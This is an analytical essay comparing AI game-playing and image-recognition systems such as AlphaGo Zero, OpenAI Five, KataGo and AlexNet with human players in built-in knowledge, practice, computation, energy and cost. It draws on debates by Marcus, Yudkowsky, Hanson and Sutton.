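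Even less is public about the version that beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind summarised the main changes in one paragraph the following year. The networks were larger and trained for longer, and the value network learned from games played by the whole program. The team repeated this process several times.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed and what stayed

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself. It started with random moves. In each position, the search, guided by the current network, produced a set of move probabilities π that were usually better than the network's own guess p. After the game, training adjusted the network to bring p closer to π and its prediction of the winner, v, closer to the actual result, z. It did this by minimising

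(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over all moves, and the last term is a standard penalty on large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ. The improved network made the next searches stronger, which gave it better moves to learn from.

| Part | AlphaGo (Fan Hui version) | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 48 planes, including liberties, captures and ladders (49 for the value network) | 17 planes: the stones in the last eight positions, and whose turn it is |
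| Human games | Used to train the policy network and the quick play-outs | None |
| Networks | Separate policy and value networks | One network for both |
| Tree search | With quick play-outs | Without play-outs |
| Rules of Go | Built in | Built in |
| Board symmetries | Built in | Built in |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its developers also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

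Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go still built into the program, which someone would have to replace before it could learn a different game. The program was given the exact rules and used them to work out the position after any sequence of moves. It had a scoring method that works even when players haven't settled their borders, and a network designed for a 19 by 19 grid. It also relied on the rules staying the same when the board is rotated or reflected, and when the colours are swapped, except for the points that compensate White for moving second.

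Other design choices were not specific to Go. The new network was a residual network, a type researchers had developed for image recognition. In a separate test, the team trained the old and new designs on the same games. Changing to a residual network raised the program's strength by more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. On the Elo scale, a player 600 points ahead wins about 97% of the time. People made both changes, so self-play alone doesn't explain the 100–0 result.

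The three days also cover only one training run. DeepMind had already trained a network in a preliminary run and used it to automatically tune the search constants. It tuned them again for a later 40-day run.

Handcrafted inputs were no longer necessary, but they were still useful. Ladders are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero, which had no handcrafted inputs for ladders, came to understand them only much later in its training. Another self-taught Go program later learned significantly faster when its developer gave it some standard Go-specific inputs.

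### Marcus's case against the blank slate

DeepMind claimed that AlphaGo Zero had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that this was overstated. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, described cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be extremely small, perhaps only a rule for adjusting numbers after a reward. But before AlphaGo Zero played its first game, its programmers had given it a tree search, convolutional layers, the rules of Go, the structure of the board and a way to exploit the board's symmetries.

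Marcus also noted that ten of the seventeen authors behind the program had worked on the original AlphaGo paper, and that another was Fan Hui. When DeepMind later applied the method to chess, it left out the part that relied on rotating the board, because a rotated chess position isn't equivalent to the original. Marcus presumed that people had made this decision from their knowledge of the two games.

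Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which Silver and Hassabis had described as learning from raw pixels. He argued that the Atari system was closer to a blank slate. Its programmers gave it no game rules, and no representation of any particular game beyond the pixels, the score and the available joystick moves. They didn't enlarge its training data with tricks specific to a game. Most importantly, in his view, they gave it no tree search. If the Atari system could not have learned to play Go at the highest level, AlphaGo Zero's success must be due in part to its extra structure.

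Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go, failed, and not reported it. The only evidence he offered was that the experiment would have been easy to do. His argument doesn't need this to be true, only that the Atari system would have fallen short at Go, which is plausible. But unreported failures would matter when counting the engineering effort, and he warned that machine learning researchers try many things and publish few of them.

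Marcus is right that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate. His complaint that DeepMind gave no hint of any limits is less fair, because DeepMind's paper listed the knowledge it had kept in the program. The paper's conclusion also made a narrower claim, that the program had no knowledge of Go "beyond basic rules". Tree search and convolution don't contradict that claim, since neither contains information about which Go moves are good.

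He also went too far in presenting the result as evidence that complex board games require built-in search trees. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using its full search. So a program could play at about a professional level without searching during the game, although this network had learned from the results of searches.

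Marcus thought AI needed more built-in structure, but he admitted that his case for it was weaker than his criticism. Nobody, he acknowledged, had systematically investigated which kinds of structure would help across a wide range of problems.

### Design choices in image classifiers

The designers of the ImageNet programs built in general assumptions about photographs, rather than game rules, tree search or a description of what a cat looks like. The main one was convolution, which lets a program recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Yann LeCun's work in 1989 made the technique practical, and Marcus quotes him as writing then that generalisation improves "as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up". By 2017 LeCun was arguing against Marcus that AI systems needed very little built-in knowledge.

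Designers also used their knowledge of photographs to create extra training examples, a technique called data augmentation. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton cropped each photograph in slightly different places and mirrored the results, which multiplied their training set by 2,048, although many of the copies were nearly identical. They reported that without these copies they would have had to use a much smaller network. They could use mirroring because they knew that a mirrored dog is still a dog. It would be a mistake in a program that reads text, because a mirrored "b" looks like a "d".

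Their 2012 network had eight layers with adjustable numbers. Over the next three years, researchers at several universities and companies kept changing the design. By 2014 the leading entries had around 20 layers, and the Microsoft network that won in 2015 had 152. Adding layers had at first made networks less accurate. When Kaiming He and his colleagues compared plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on a smaller set of images, the deeper one made more mistakes even on its training images.

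Their solution was the residual network. A block of layers in an ordinary network has to produce its entire output from its input, x. In a residual network, the block computes only a correction F(x), and the network adds it to the input:

output = x + F(x)

If a block isn't useful, it can leave its input x unchanged by learning to make F(x) zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce x. This made much deeper networks trainable. The idea came from people who had examined why their earlier designs failed. The design wasn't specific to recognizing dogs or keyboards, and DeepMind used it for Go two years later.

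The hours behind image recognition are even harder to count than those behind AlphaGo, because the work was spread over so many groups. Each year's entrants in the ImageNet contest could read about the previous year's winners and copy what had worked. Researchers also tended to keep design changes that improved their ImageNet scores. A network given only the training photographs could therefore benefit from years of human decisions based on test results.

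### What the simpler design shows about general AI

AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessor with fewer parts designed for Go, which is evidence against the view that engineers put the skill there by hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how much it proved. They had long argued over whether AI might improve suddenly across many fields, which they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialised parts from many companies. Yudkowsky thought that a system's architecture, or basic design, could matter more.

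In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky saw the program as evidence for his side. People had developed opening patterns and tactics over centuries and taught them to children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero discarded all of this and became stronger. A single laboratory achieved this, and in about two years Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, but argued that such a simple system should not have done so well if every field required its own large store of human expertise.

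He slightly oversimplified the design when he wrote that AlphaGo Zero was built entirely out of neural nets, because it also used a tree search that people had written. He also suggested that others might be unable to build it because DeepMind had special expertise in using existing ideas such as residual networks. That expertise is also a human contribution, though it concerns learning systems rather than Go.

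Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that do particular jobs better than people. Computers sort lists better than people can, and linear regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others, often makes better predictions. These tools had not brought anyone close to human-level general AI, and AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. Software developers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and usually find the complexity harder to manage than the tools. He thought the best evidence about how complex a broadly capable system has to be would come from broadly capable systems, such as the human brain, and that a program that does one thing well with one simple tool can't provide much evidence.

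Hanson has a stronger argument than Yudkowsky on what AlphaGo Zero shows about general capability. Go has exact rules that a programmer can write down, no hidden information, and a clear winner at the end of every game. These properties let the program produce its own training data and check its own results. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but most human work lacks this structure.

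Hanson's count of "one more tool" is too low, though, because engineers had used closely related neural networks for photographs, Atari games and Go. A method that replaces specialised designs in several fields is stronger evidence of generality than a new method that works in only one. Even so, only the training method was general. Engineers had to supply the rules and choose the inputs each time, and the finished Go network could play nothing else.

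In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress eventually stalls. The breakthrough then comes from general methods that can use more computation, mainly search and learning. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. He reasoned that because computing keeps getting cheaper, these methods will in time overtake those that depend on human knowledge.

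The history of Go programs largely supports Sutton. Silver and colleagues mention NeuroGo, an earlier program that learned from self-play and had a sophisticated network based on Go concepts such as territory and eyes, but reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Zero also learned from self-play, but had none of these concepts built in. Sutton recognized that some built-in assumptions remained, since modern vision networks still used convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

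AlphaGo Zero needed less human design work than AlphaGo. Nobody had to design input planes for ladders or patterns for the quick play-outs, or collect games between strong players. Computation replaced much of this work, as the program generated millions of games and ran 1,600 simulations for each move. But people still had to invent a training method that could turn that computation into skill. Sutton's essay explains why such methods win but leaves out the work of finding them.

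This general design work should count for less against a system than work that is useful for only one game. If the same residual network helps with both photographs and Go, it would be unfair to count all the work of designing it against each system. The Go-specific work that computation replaced is a different case, because AlphaGo Zero still had to get the information through self-play. In Chollet's terms, DeepMind gave the program fewer priors about Go and more experience. His formula divides by the sum of priors and experience, so this exchange does not by itself raise the program's intelligence score.

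## Training data and practice compared with human experience

DeepMind published how many games AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and anyone can make a rough estimate of how many a professional plays.

### Games of Go

The AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui first learned from 29.4 million positions from 160,000 human games. It then played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind generated another 30 million games to train the value network and used one position from each. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run and 29 million in the later 40-day run.

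AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, fewer than its predecessor, but it learned from whole games instead of single positions. At 150 moves a game, the length Koch used, those games contain more than 700 million positions.

Suppose a professional plays 5 games a day for 30 years. That makes 5 × 365 × 30 = 54,750 games, and 4,900,000 / 54,750 is about 89. The three-day run therefore contained as many games as 89 such careers, and one person playing at that rate would need almost 2,700 years to get through them. The answer depends a lot on the assumed career:

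| Games a day | Years | Games in a career | Careers in the 3-day run | Careers in the 40-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 14,600 | 336 | 1,986 |
| 5 | 30 | 54,750 | 89 | 530 |
| 10 | 40 | 146,000 | 34 | 199 |

These ratios somewhat overstate how much more practice AlphaGo Zero needed than a professional, because it ended up far stronger than any professional. After 36 hours of training, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. If it played at a steady rate, it had completed about 2.45 million games by then, or 45 careers of 54,750 games. Professionals also learn from games they didn't play. If our hypothetical professional studies two recorded games for each one played, the three-day run equals about 30 careers instead of 89.

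Under any plausible assumption, the program played more games than a human player does. But the number of games is only a rough measure of experience in Chollet's sense, because many of the 4.9 million games must have repeated things the program already knew.

### StarCraft and Dota 2

After Go, DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides act at the same time and can't see the whole map. In January 2019, DeepMind said that each version of the program had experienced up to 200 years of play during 14 days of training. Someone who plays eight hours a day for ten years accumulates 29,200 hours, or 3.3 years of continuous play, so 200 years is about 60 times as much. The version that DeepMind described in *Nature* later that year ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but it had started by imitating 971,000 recorded human games.

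OpenAI Five had much more practice at its game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI (2019) reported that the program played against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months. That is about 13,500 times as much as our ten-year player played.

The Dota 2 program needed a constant supply of new games. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of reusing data early in training. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from learning to play competently. A professional player, by contrast, can spend an evening reviewing one lost game.

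Another reason is that the engineers kept changing the program while it trained and had to keep up with new versions of the game. They carried the partly trained network through more than twenty major changes. Later they trained a second copy using the finished design from the start. It took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and it won more than 98% of its games against the original. If practice fell in proportion to computation, 9,000 years of it would have been enough. But the engineers knew which design to use only because of the first ten months of training.

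OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but the program supported only 17 (Chollet says 16). With 17 heroes there are 6,188 possible teams of five, and with 117 there are about 168 million. OpenAI also removed some items that let a player control several units at once. Engineers wrote the rules for the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. The program received about 16,000 numbers describing the game instead of a picture of the screen, so it had all the visible information at once, while a person has to click around to find it.

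OpenAI Five's early results against strong Dota 2 players were mixed. OpenAI reported that people won the third game at an exhibition in August 2018, after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the program. Later that month it lost both its games against top players in Vancouver, although OpenAI judged in *The International 2018* (2018) that it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. By then it had about 10,000 years of practice. OpenAI mainly trained it for longer, and on 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

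Five days after OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OpenAI let the public play against it. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that one win over the champions doesn't prove that a program can handle everything people might try. In four days, OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, or 99.4%. The human side abandoned 3,140 of those games, sometimes before play had properly started. Without them, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

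Chollet interpreted the same event very differently, calling the program "very brittle" because players who weren't champions had found strategies to beat it reliably within days. OpenAI's figures only partly support him, because just 29 teams, fewer than one in a hundred, won any games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won 10 of the 42 games the program lost, and that only three other teams won three in a row. (These counts are slightly inconsistent, since 29 teams with those records would have at least 44 wins.) The ten wins suggest that one team had found a repeatable strategy, but most teams that tried to beat the program failed, and leaving that out is misleading. However, OpenAI closed the event after four days and retired the program from competition, so a winning strategy had little time to spread.

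Chollet's other complaint, that OpenAI Five never learned the full game, is stronger. Thousands of years of practice with some heroes did not make it easy to add others. OpenAI spent several weeks training versions with up to 25 heroes. They played the new heroes at about the level of the top 5% of players, but weren't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI didn't have time to find out why, but thought the problem was solvable, perhaps with a larger network or more training. It also pointed out that people struggle to learn a hero that everyone else has already mastered.

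OpenAI's program had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but it could also play on a team with people. OpenAI had assumed that this would need special training.

OpenAI conceded that its methods required "massive amounts of experience", which can be impractical outside games and simulations, and said that reducing this amount was a next challenge.

### Atari games in two hours

Researchers have made the most progress on comparing machine and human practice by using Atari games. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis et al., 2017) reports that people learning several of these games played well within minutes, while the best programs of the time needed hundreds of hours.

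Researchers then created a benchmark that limits the practice, known as Atari 100k. A program may make only 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts for four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second, so the total is 100,000 × 4 / 60 = 6,667 seconds, or a little under two hours. The usual score is

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so 0% means the program plays no better than random button presses, and 100% means it equals a human tester.

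*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which had an average score of 194% and a median of 109%. The average is higher because a program can score many times what the tester did in a few games, so the median is the better guide. EfficientZero learns to predict what will happen in the game and uses those predictions to search ahead, a method that descends from AlphaGo Zero. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which reached about human level without searching ahead. BBF used a larger network and learned from the same recorded play many times over, although such reuse had failed for OpenAI Five. EfficientZero V2 (2024) raised the average further and also learned to control simulated robots.

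In six years, the practice neural networks needed for a human-level score at many Atari games fell by a factor of about 500. These programs practised each game for about as long as the human tester, who had about two hours. More hand-written knowledge of each game can't explain the drop, since the programs use the same method for all 26. These results are a serious problem for the view that neural networks will always need far more practice than people.

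But people still learn faster at the start, as Tsividis and colleagues found, even if some of that speed comes from what they already know about objects and other games. Earlier programs could also learn the 26 games, which leave out some of the hardest, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before scoring. Researchers normally train a separate copy of the program for each game, so two hours of practice on one game doesn't shorten the two hours needed for the next.

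In *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, George (2017) argued that researchers could solve almost any narrow task with enough data and computation. He wanted them to use "human-level" only for tests that require learning from few examples, coping with data unlike the training data, and handling new tasks. Programs that learn Atari games from two hours of play have made good progress on the first requirement, but their benchmark, Atari 100k, doesn't test the other two.

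### Labelled photographs

The ImageNet contest gave each program about 1.2 million labelled photographs, roughly 1,200 for each of the 1,000 categories. The photographs came from a collection of some 14 million images, whose creators hired about 49,000 people in 167 countries through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to check what the pictures showed. A person who looked at one image per second for eight hours a day would need more than a year to see all 14 million.

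The two people in the human comparison could look at 13 labelled examples for each category, or 13,000 in total, which is about 1% of what the programs had (Orhan, 2021, *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*). One person's error rate of 5.1% became the human figure, and the other's was 12.0%.

The number of images alone doesn't show that machines need more visual experience than people. Orhan collected 1,301 hours of video, which is only 54 days. At five frames a second, that is about 23 million frames, nearly twenty times the number of images in the ImageNet training set. A child has seen much more than that by the age of two, but almost none of it is labelled. Orhan therefore wanted to know how much ordinary visual experience a network would need before a few labelled examples were enough.

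### Estimates of the visual experience a network needs

Most of Orhan's video came from films and cameras that children and adults wore on their heads. He trained networks on it with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from pictures without labels. For example, it may learn to identify which five-minute stretch of video a frame came from. He then gave each network 13,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, the same number as the human participants had, and tested it. He set human level at a top-5 accuracy of 90%. His two methods reached 42.6% and 43.7%.

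To estimate how much more video they would need, he repeated the experiment with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the video, and drew a straight line through the results. The line had the form

accuracy = a + b × log(hours of video)

so each tenfold increase in video adds the same number of percentage points. For one method, the line reached 90% after 0.9 million years of video. For the other, called DINO, it took 1.4 billion years.

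The two estimates are so far apart because small differences in slope greatly change how much video is needed. Both methods had about 47 points to gain. The first gained roughly 7 points for every tenfold increase in video, so it would need almost seven such increases. DINO gained roughly 4.6, so it would need ten. The uncertainty is just as large, with a 95% range for DINO from 30 million to 300 billion years.

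Orhan also noted that people had surely seen labelled examples of many categories before the experiment. When he doubled the number of labelled photographs to allow for this, the estimates fell to 6,400 years and 2.3 million years. Both are still far longer than a human life, but estimates that change this much when the labels double should not be relied on heavily as measurements.

Two years later he reached a very different conclusion. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, used 4,971 hours of video and trained 78 networks of different sizes, some of them on sharper images. This time his formula multiplied three terms, one each for the amount of video, the size of the network and the number of pixels. If all three grew together, he estimated, 2.3 years of video would be enough. (That is 2.3 years without sleep, or about three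 and a half with eight hours of sleep a night.)

| Estimate | What grows | Labelled photographs | Years of video to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first method | Video only | About 1% of ImageNet | 0.9 million |
| 2021, DINO | Video only | About 1% | 1.4 billion |
| 2021, first method | Video only | 2% | 6,400 |
| 2021, DINO | Video only | 2% | 2.3 million |
| 2023 | Video, network size and pixels | 2% | 2.3 |

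Orhan again got one million to 100 million years when he kept the network and the images small and increased only the amount of video, so the 2023 estimate doesn't show that the earlier calculations were wrong. He argues that the early networks were tiny compared with the brain and were given blurry pictures, so blaming their poor results on inefficient learning alone was misleading.

The figure of 2.3 years is a projection. The best network he trained reached 71.4% with the extra labels and 59.8% with the same number as the human participants. With the smaller number, even the projected network would reach only 83.5%. His 90% standard is also low, because the better of the two people was right about 95% of the time. For distorted pictures and sketches, he projected that a network would need 14.2 years of video to reach 70.6%, slightly below the human average of 72.3%.

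### What children's head cameras recorded

About three quarters of Orhan's later video came from adults, but newer experiments use more video from children. The BabyView collection contains more than 800 hours from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026).

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on 868 hours of BabyView video, about three months of a child's waking life. The network receives one complete frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. To do this well, it has to learn how things move. The researchers can then use its predictions for other tasks, such as finding the outline of a cup. They shift a small patch of the cup in the picture and check which other parts the network predicts will move with it.

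The network tracked movement and outlined objects almost as well as systems trained on labelled data, though it never saw a label itself. The best of those systems still outlined objects slightly better. The network correctly identified which of two points was further away more than 90% of the time. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. This is some of the best evidence so far that a network can learn useful things about the visible world from no more experience than a child has.

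The way a network receives its experience also matters. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) imitated how a baby's eyesight develops by training networks on video that started grey and blurry and gradually gained colour and detail. These networks recognised objects better than networks given ordinary self-supervised training, including when the video came from babies' head cameras.

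None of this closes the gap on naming the objects in images, the task that made image classifiers famous. Aw and colleagues didn't try to teach their network to name objects, and they report that other self-supervised methods still do much worse with children's video than with collections like ImageNet. *EgoBabyVLM* mentions a 2024 network that learned to connect some words with objects from 61 hours of one child's recordings, but says it is unclear how robust or general such learning is.

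The saving in data also depended on design work. Aw and colleagues wrote the procedures that turn the network's predictions into outlines and distances, and they compare these procedures to circuits that evolution might have built into the brain. With a simpler procedure that only matched similar features, the same network did worse on every task. In Chollet's terms, their system needed less experience partly because it started with more priors.

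## Computing power, energy and money

AlphaGo Zero needed four TPUs to play a match, but its three days of training took far more chips. Accounts of the program often mention how little hardware it used. Yudkowsky opened his post about it by noting that it used four TPUs and became superhuman after three days of self-play. Both facts are correct, but the first applies only to playing.

### Hardware for matches and for training

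A TPU (tensor processing unit) is a chip that Google designed for neural networks. Most other laboratories use GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first developed for video games. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo ran on 176 GPUs against Fan Hui and 48 TPUs against Lee Sedol, so the program used fewer chips in the later match even though it had become stronger.

DeepMind updated AlphaGo Zero's network on 64 GPUs and 19 ordinary servers, but didn't say how many TPUs played the millions of training games. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) suspected that playing these games was the most expensive part of training and called the total cost unknown.

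The published speed allows a rough estimate. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so at 150 moves a game the three-day run contained

4,900,000 × 150 × 0.4 = 294 million seconds of play.

Three days is 259,200 seconds, so about 1,100 games must have been running at any time. If each game occupied one TPU, AlphaGo Zero would have trained on nearly 300 times as many TPUs as it used in a match.

AlphaZero, a later and more general version that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), provides a check on this method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played its training games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs and adjusted its network on 64 newer ones. It played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, at 0.2 seconds a move. The same calculation gives about 5,100 TPUs, close to the 5,000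 actually used.

Neither paper gives a total in FLOP, but the size of the network makes an estimate possible. The three-day AlphaGo Zero had 20 blocks of two layers, and each layer applied 256 × 256 filters of nine numbers at 361 points. One look at a position therefore took

20 × 2 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 = 8.5 billion multiplications,

or about 17 billion operations with the additions. Multiplying this by the number of games, 150 moves a game and the number of simulations per move (1,600 for AlphaGo Zero and 800 for AlphaZero) gives the last column below. The network in the 40-day run was twice as deep.

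| Program | Match hardware | Training hardware | Training time | Training compute (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 48 TPUs | Unpublished | Several months | Too little information |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4 TPUs | 64 GPUs, 19 servers and perhaps 1,100 TPUs | 3 days | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 4 TPUs | Number of TPUs unpublished | 40 days | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
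| AlphaZero, Go only | 4 TPUs | 5,064 TPUs | 34 hours | 4.3 × 10²² FLOP |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because self-play games may be longer or shorter than 150 moves and the programs could sometimes reuse earlier calculations.

Nearly all of this compute went into producing games. In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero learned from 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions. If learning from a position takes three times as much computation as evaluating it, the learning took about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half of one percent of the total. Since the hardware was mostly used to generate practice games, treating hardware and practice as two separate advantages over a human player would mostly be double counting.

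Training times are also of little use without the number of chips. After eight hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, but it used 5,000 TPUs, and a single TPU would need more than four and a half years to do the same work.

Researchers had some of the necessary ideas long before they had this much hardware. According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), Go researchers had trained a network through self-play by 1997 and used one to narrow the choice of moves by 1999, but nobody had scaled such a system close to AlphaGo's level. Hardware alone wouldn't have been enough either. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) guess that simply enlarging DeepMind's early Atari program until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute.

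### Independent replications

Yudkowsky suggested that other groups might be unable to build AlphaGo Zero because they couldn't get TPUs. Within about two years, several had built similar programs on GPUs. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists PhoenixGo, from the Chinese company Tencent, and Leela Zero, for which volunteers contributed the computing power. The two replications with the clearest cost records are ELF OpenGo, from Facebook, and KataGo, which David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street developed.

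Tian and colleagues trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 GPUs that played games and 8 that adjusted the network. The run lasted about 16 days and produced around 20 million games. They judged the program superhuman after 9 days. They had to find some settings by experiment because DeepMind hadn't published them.

Facebook AI's *ELF OpenGo* page says that the program trained on 2,000 GPUs and then beat four of the world's top 30 professionals 20–0 using a single GPU. This account combines two versions of the program. An earlier prototype played the professionals, and nobody can reproduce its training because the team changed the code along the way. The version from the documented run was about 150 Elo points stronger, so it was very probably superhuman too. The prototype had 50 seconds for each move, enough for about 80,000 simulations, while its human opponents could take as long as they liked.

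KataGo needed much less computing power. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years (27 × 19 / 365), during which it played 4.2 million games. He puts ELF OpenGo at 74 GPU-years, counting only the 13 or 14 days before its final version, and claims that KataGo used about 50 times less computation. KataGo still beat ELF OpenGo, winning between 60% and 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches.

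Wu tested where the saving came from by removing one technique at a time and measuring how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength:

| Technique | Speed-up | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only some moves, so that more games finish | 1.37 | No |
| Trying out more unusual moves without learning from the bad ones | 1.25 | No |
| Letting the network use information from the whole board at once | 1.60 | No |
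| Predicting the opponent's reply as well as the next move | 1.30 | No |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 | Yes |
| Inputs such as liberties and ladders, and two small shortcuts | 1.55 | Yes |

Multiplying the individual training speedups gives a factor of about 3.6 for the general techniques, about 2.6 for the Go-specific ones, and 9.1 for all of them. That leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu thinks that his test runs, which lasted only two days, underestimated some techniques, and that differences in software and hardware explain part of the rest.

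*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper about ways to defeat KataGo, puts the training of the program's later networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as much as the 2019 run. Wu had shown that a superhuman program could be trained with relatively little computing power, but developers went on using more to make it stronger.

None of these groups published what it spent, but rental prices allow a rough estimate of the computing cost. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the main ELF OpenGo run would cost about $1.5 million, the 2019 KataGo run about $25,000 and the later KataGo networks more than $700,000. Salaries could easily exceed these amounts. At an assumed $200,000 a year, the upper estimate of 40 person-years for the first AlphaGo would come to $8 million.

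### An energy comparison

A human brain uses about 20 watts. Over 30 years, that is

20 × 24 × 365 × 30 = 5.3 million watt-hours, or about 5,300 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

We can estimate the energy used to train each program by multiplying the number of chips by the training time and the power each chip draws. The figures below cover only the chips and assume 300 watts for a GPU or a second-generation TPU and 75 watts for a first-generation TPU.

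| Training run | Chips and time | Energy (kWh) | 30-year brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go only | 5,064 TPUs, 34 hours | 13,400 | 2.5 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,008 GPUs, 16 days | 231,000 | 44 |
| KataGo, 2019 | 27 GPUs, 19 days | 3,700 | 0.7 |
| KataGo, later networks | 15,000 GPU-days | 108,000 | 20 |

Including the rest of each machine and the cooling might double these figures, which would put KataGo's 2019 run at 1.4 brains. Failed experiments and preliminary runs would add more. Even then, a person's brain and a superhuman Go program can use similar amounts of energy.

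The comparison favors the program even more if it only has to match a professional. Wu's two-day test runs reached roughly professional strength. If each used 27 GPUs, it took about 390 kWh, which a brain uses in a little over two years. The popular belief that a Go program needs vastly more energy than a person to play at the same level was roughly right for ELF OpenGo but not for KataGo.

The energy comparison does not show that KataGo learns more efficiently than a person, because a professional's brain also spends those 30 years seeing, walking, talking and remembering people's names. It would have used nearly the same energy if the person had never played Go, so the extra energy for learning Go may be tiny. But a brain needs a body, which uses several times as much energy, and a professional also needs teachers and opponents.

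Programs have an advantage over human players because a trained network can be copied. Tian's team and Wu put their trained networks online, so anyone with a suitable computer can now run a program that plays at a superhuman level without repeating the training. If 1,000 people use a copy of ELF OpenGo, each copy's share of the training energy is 231 kWh. A professional can't copy their knowledge into a student, who also needs years of practice.

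Running a copy still takes energy. The four TPUs that AlphaGo Zero used in a match would draw 300 watts at the assumed rate, 15 times as much as a brain, and the 48 used against Lee Sedol would draw 180 times as much as a brain. Extra computation during a game makes a program stronger. Tian and colleagues found that doubling ELF OpenGo's simulations added around 200 Elo points, enough to win about three games in four against the same program without the extra search.

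### Image classifiers

The image classifiers that started the rush to neural networks needed far less computing power than the Go programs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained their 2012 network, which people now call AlexNet, on two graphics cards. Hernandez and Brown retrained it and counted 0.77 billion operations per photograph, with 90 passes through 1.28 million photographs. These operations appear to be multiplications that each come with an addition, so with the same allowance for learning as before, the total is

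0.77 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.28 million × 90 = 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used roughly 40,000 times as much computation as training the image classifier. The objection that the skill came from huge hardware therefore applies less to image recognition than to Go, though image classifiers depended more on people to label the data.

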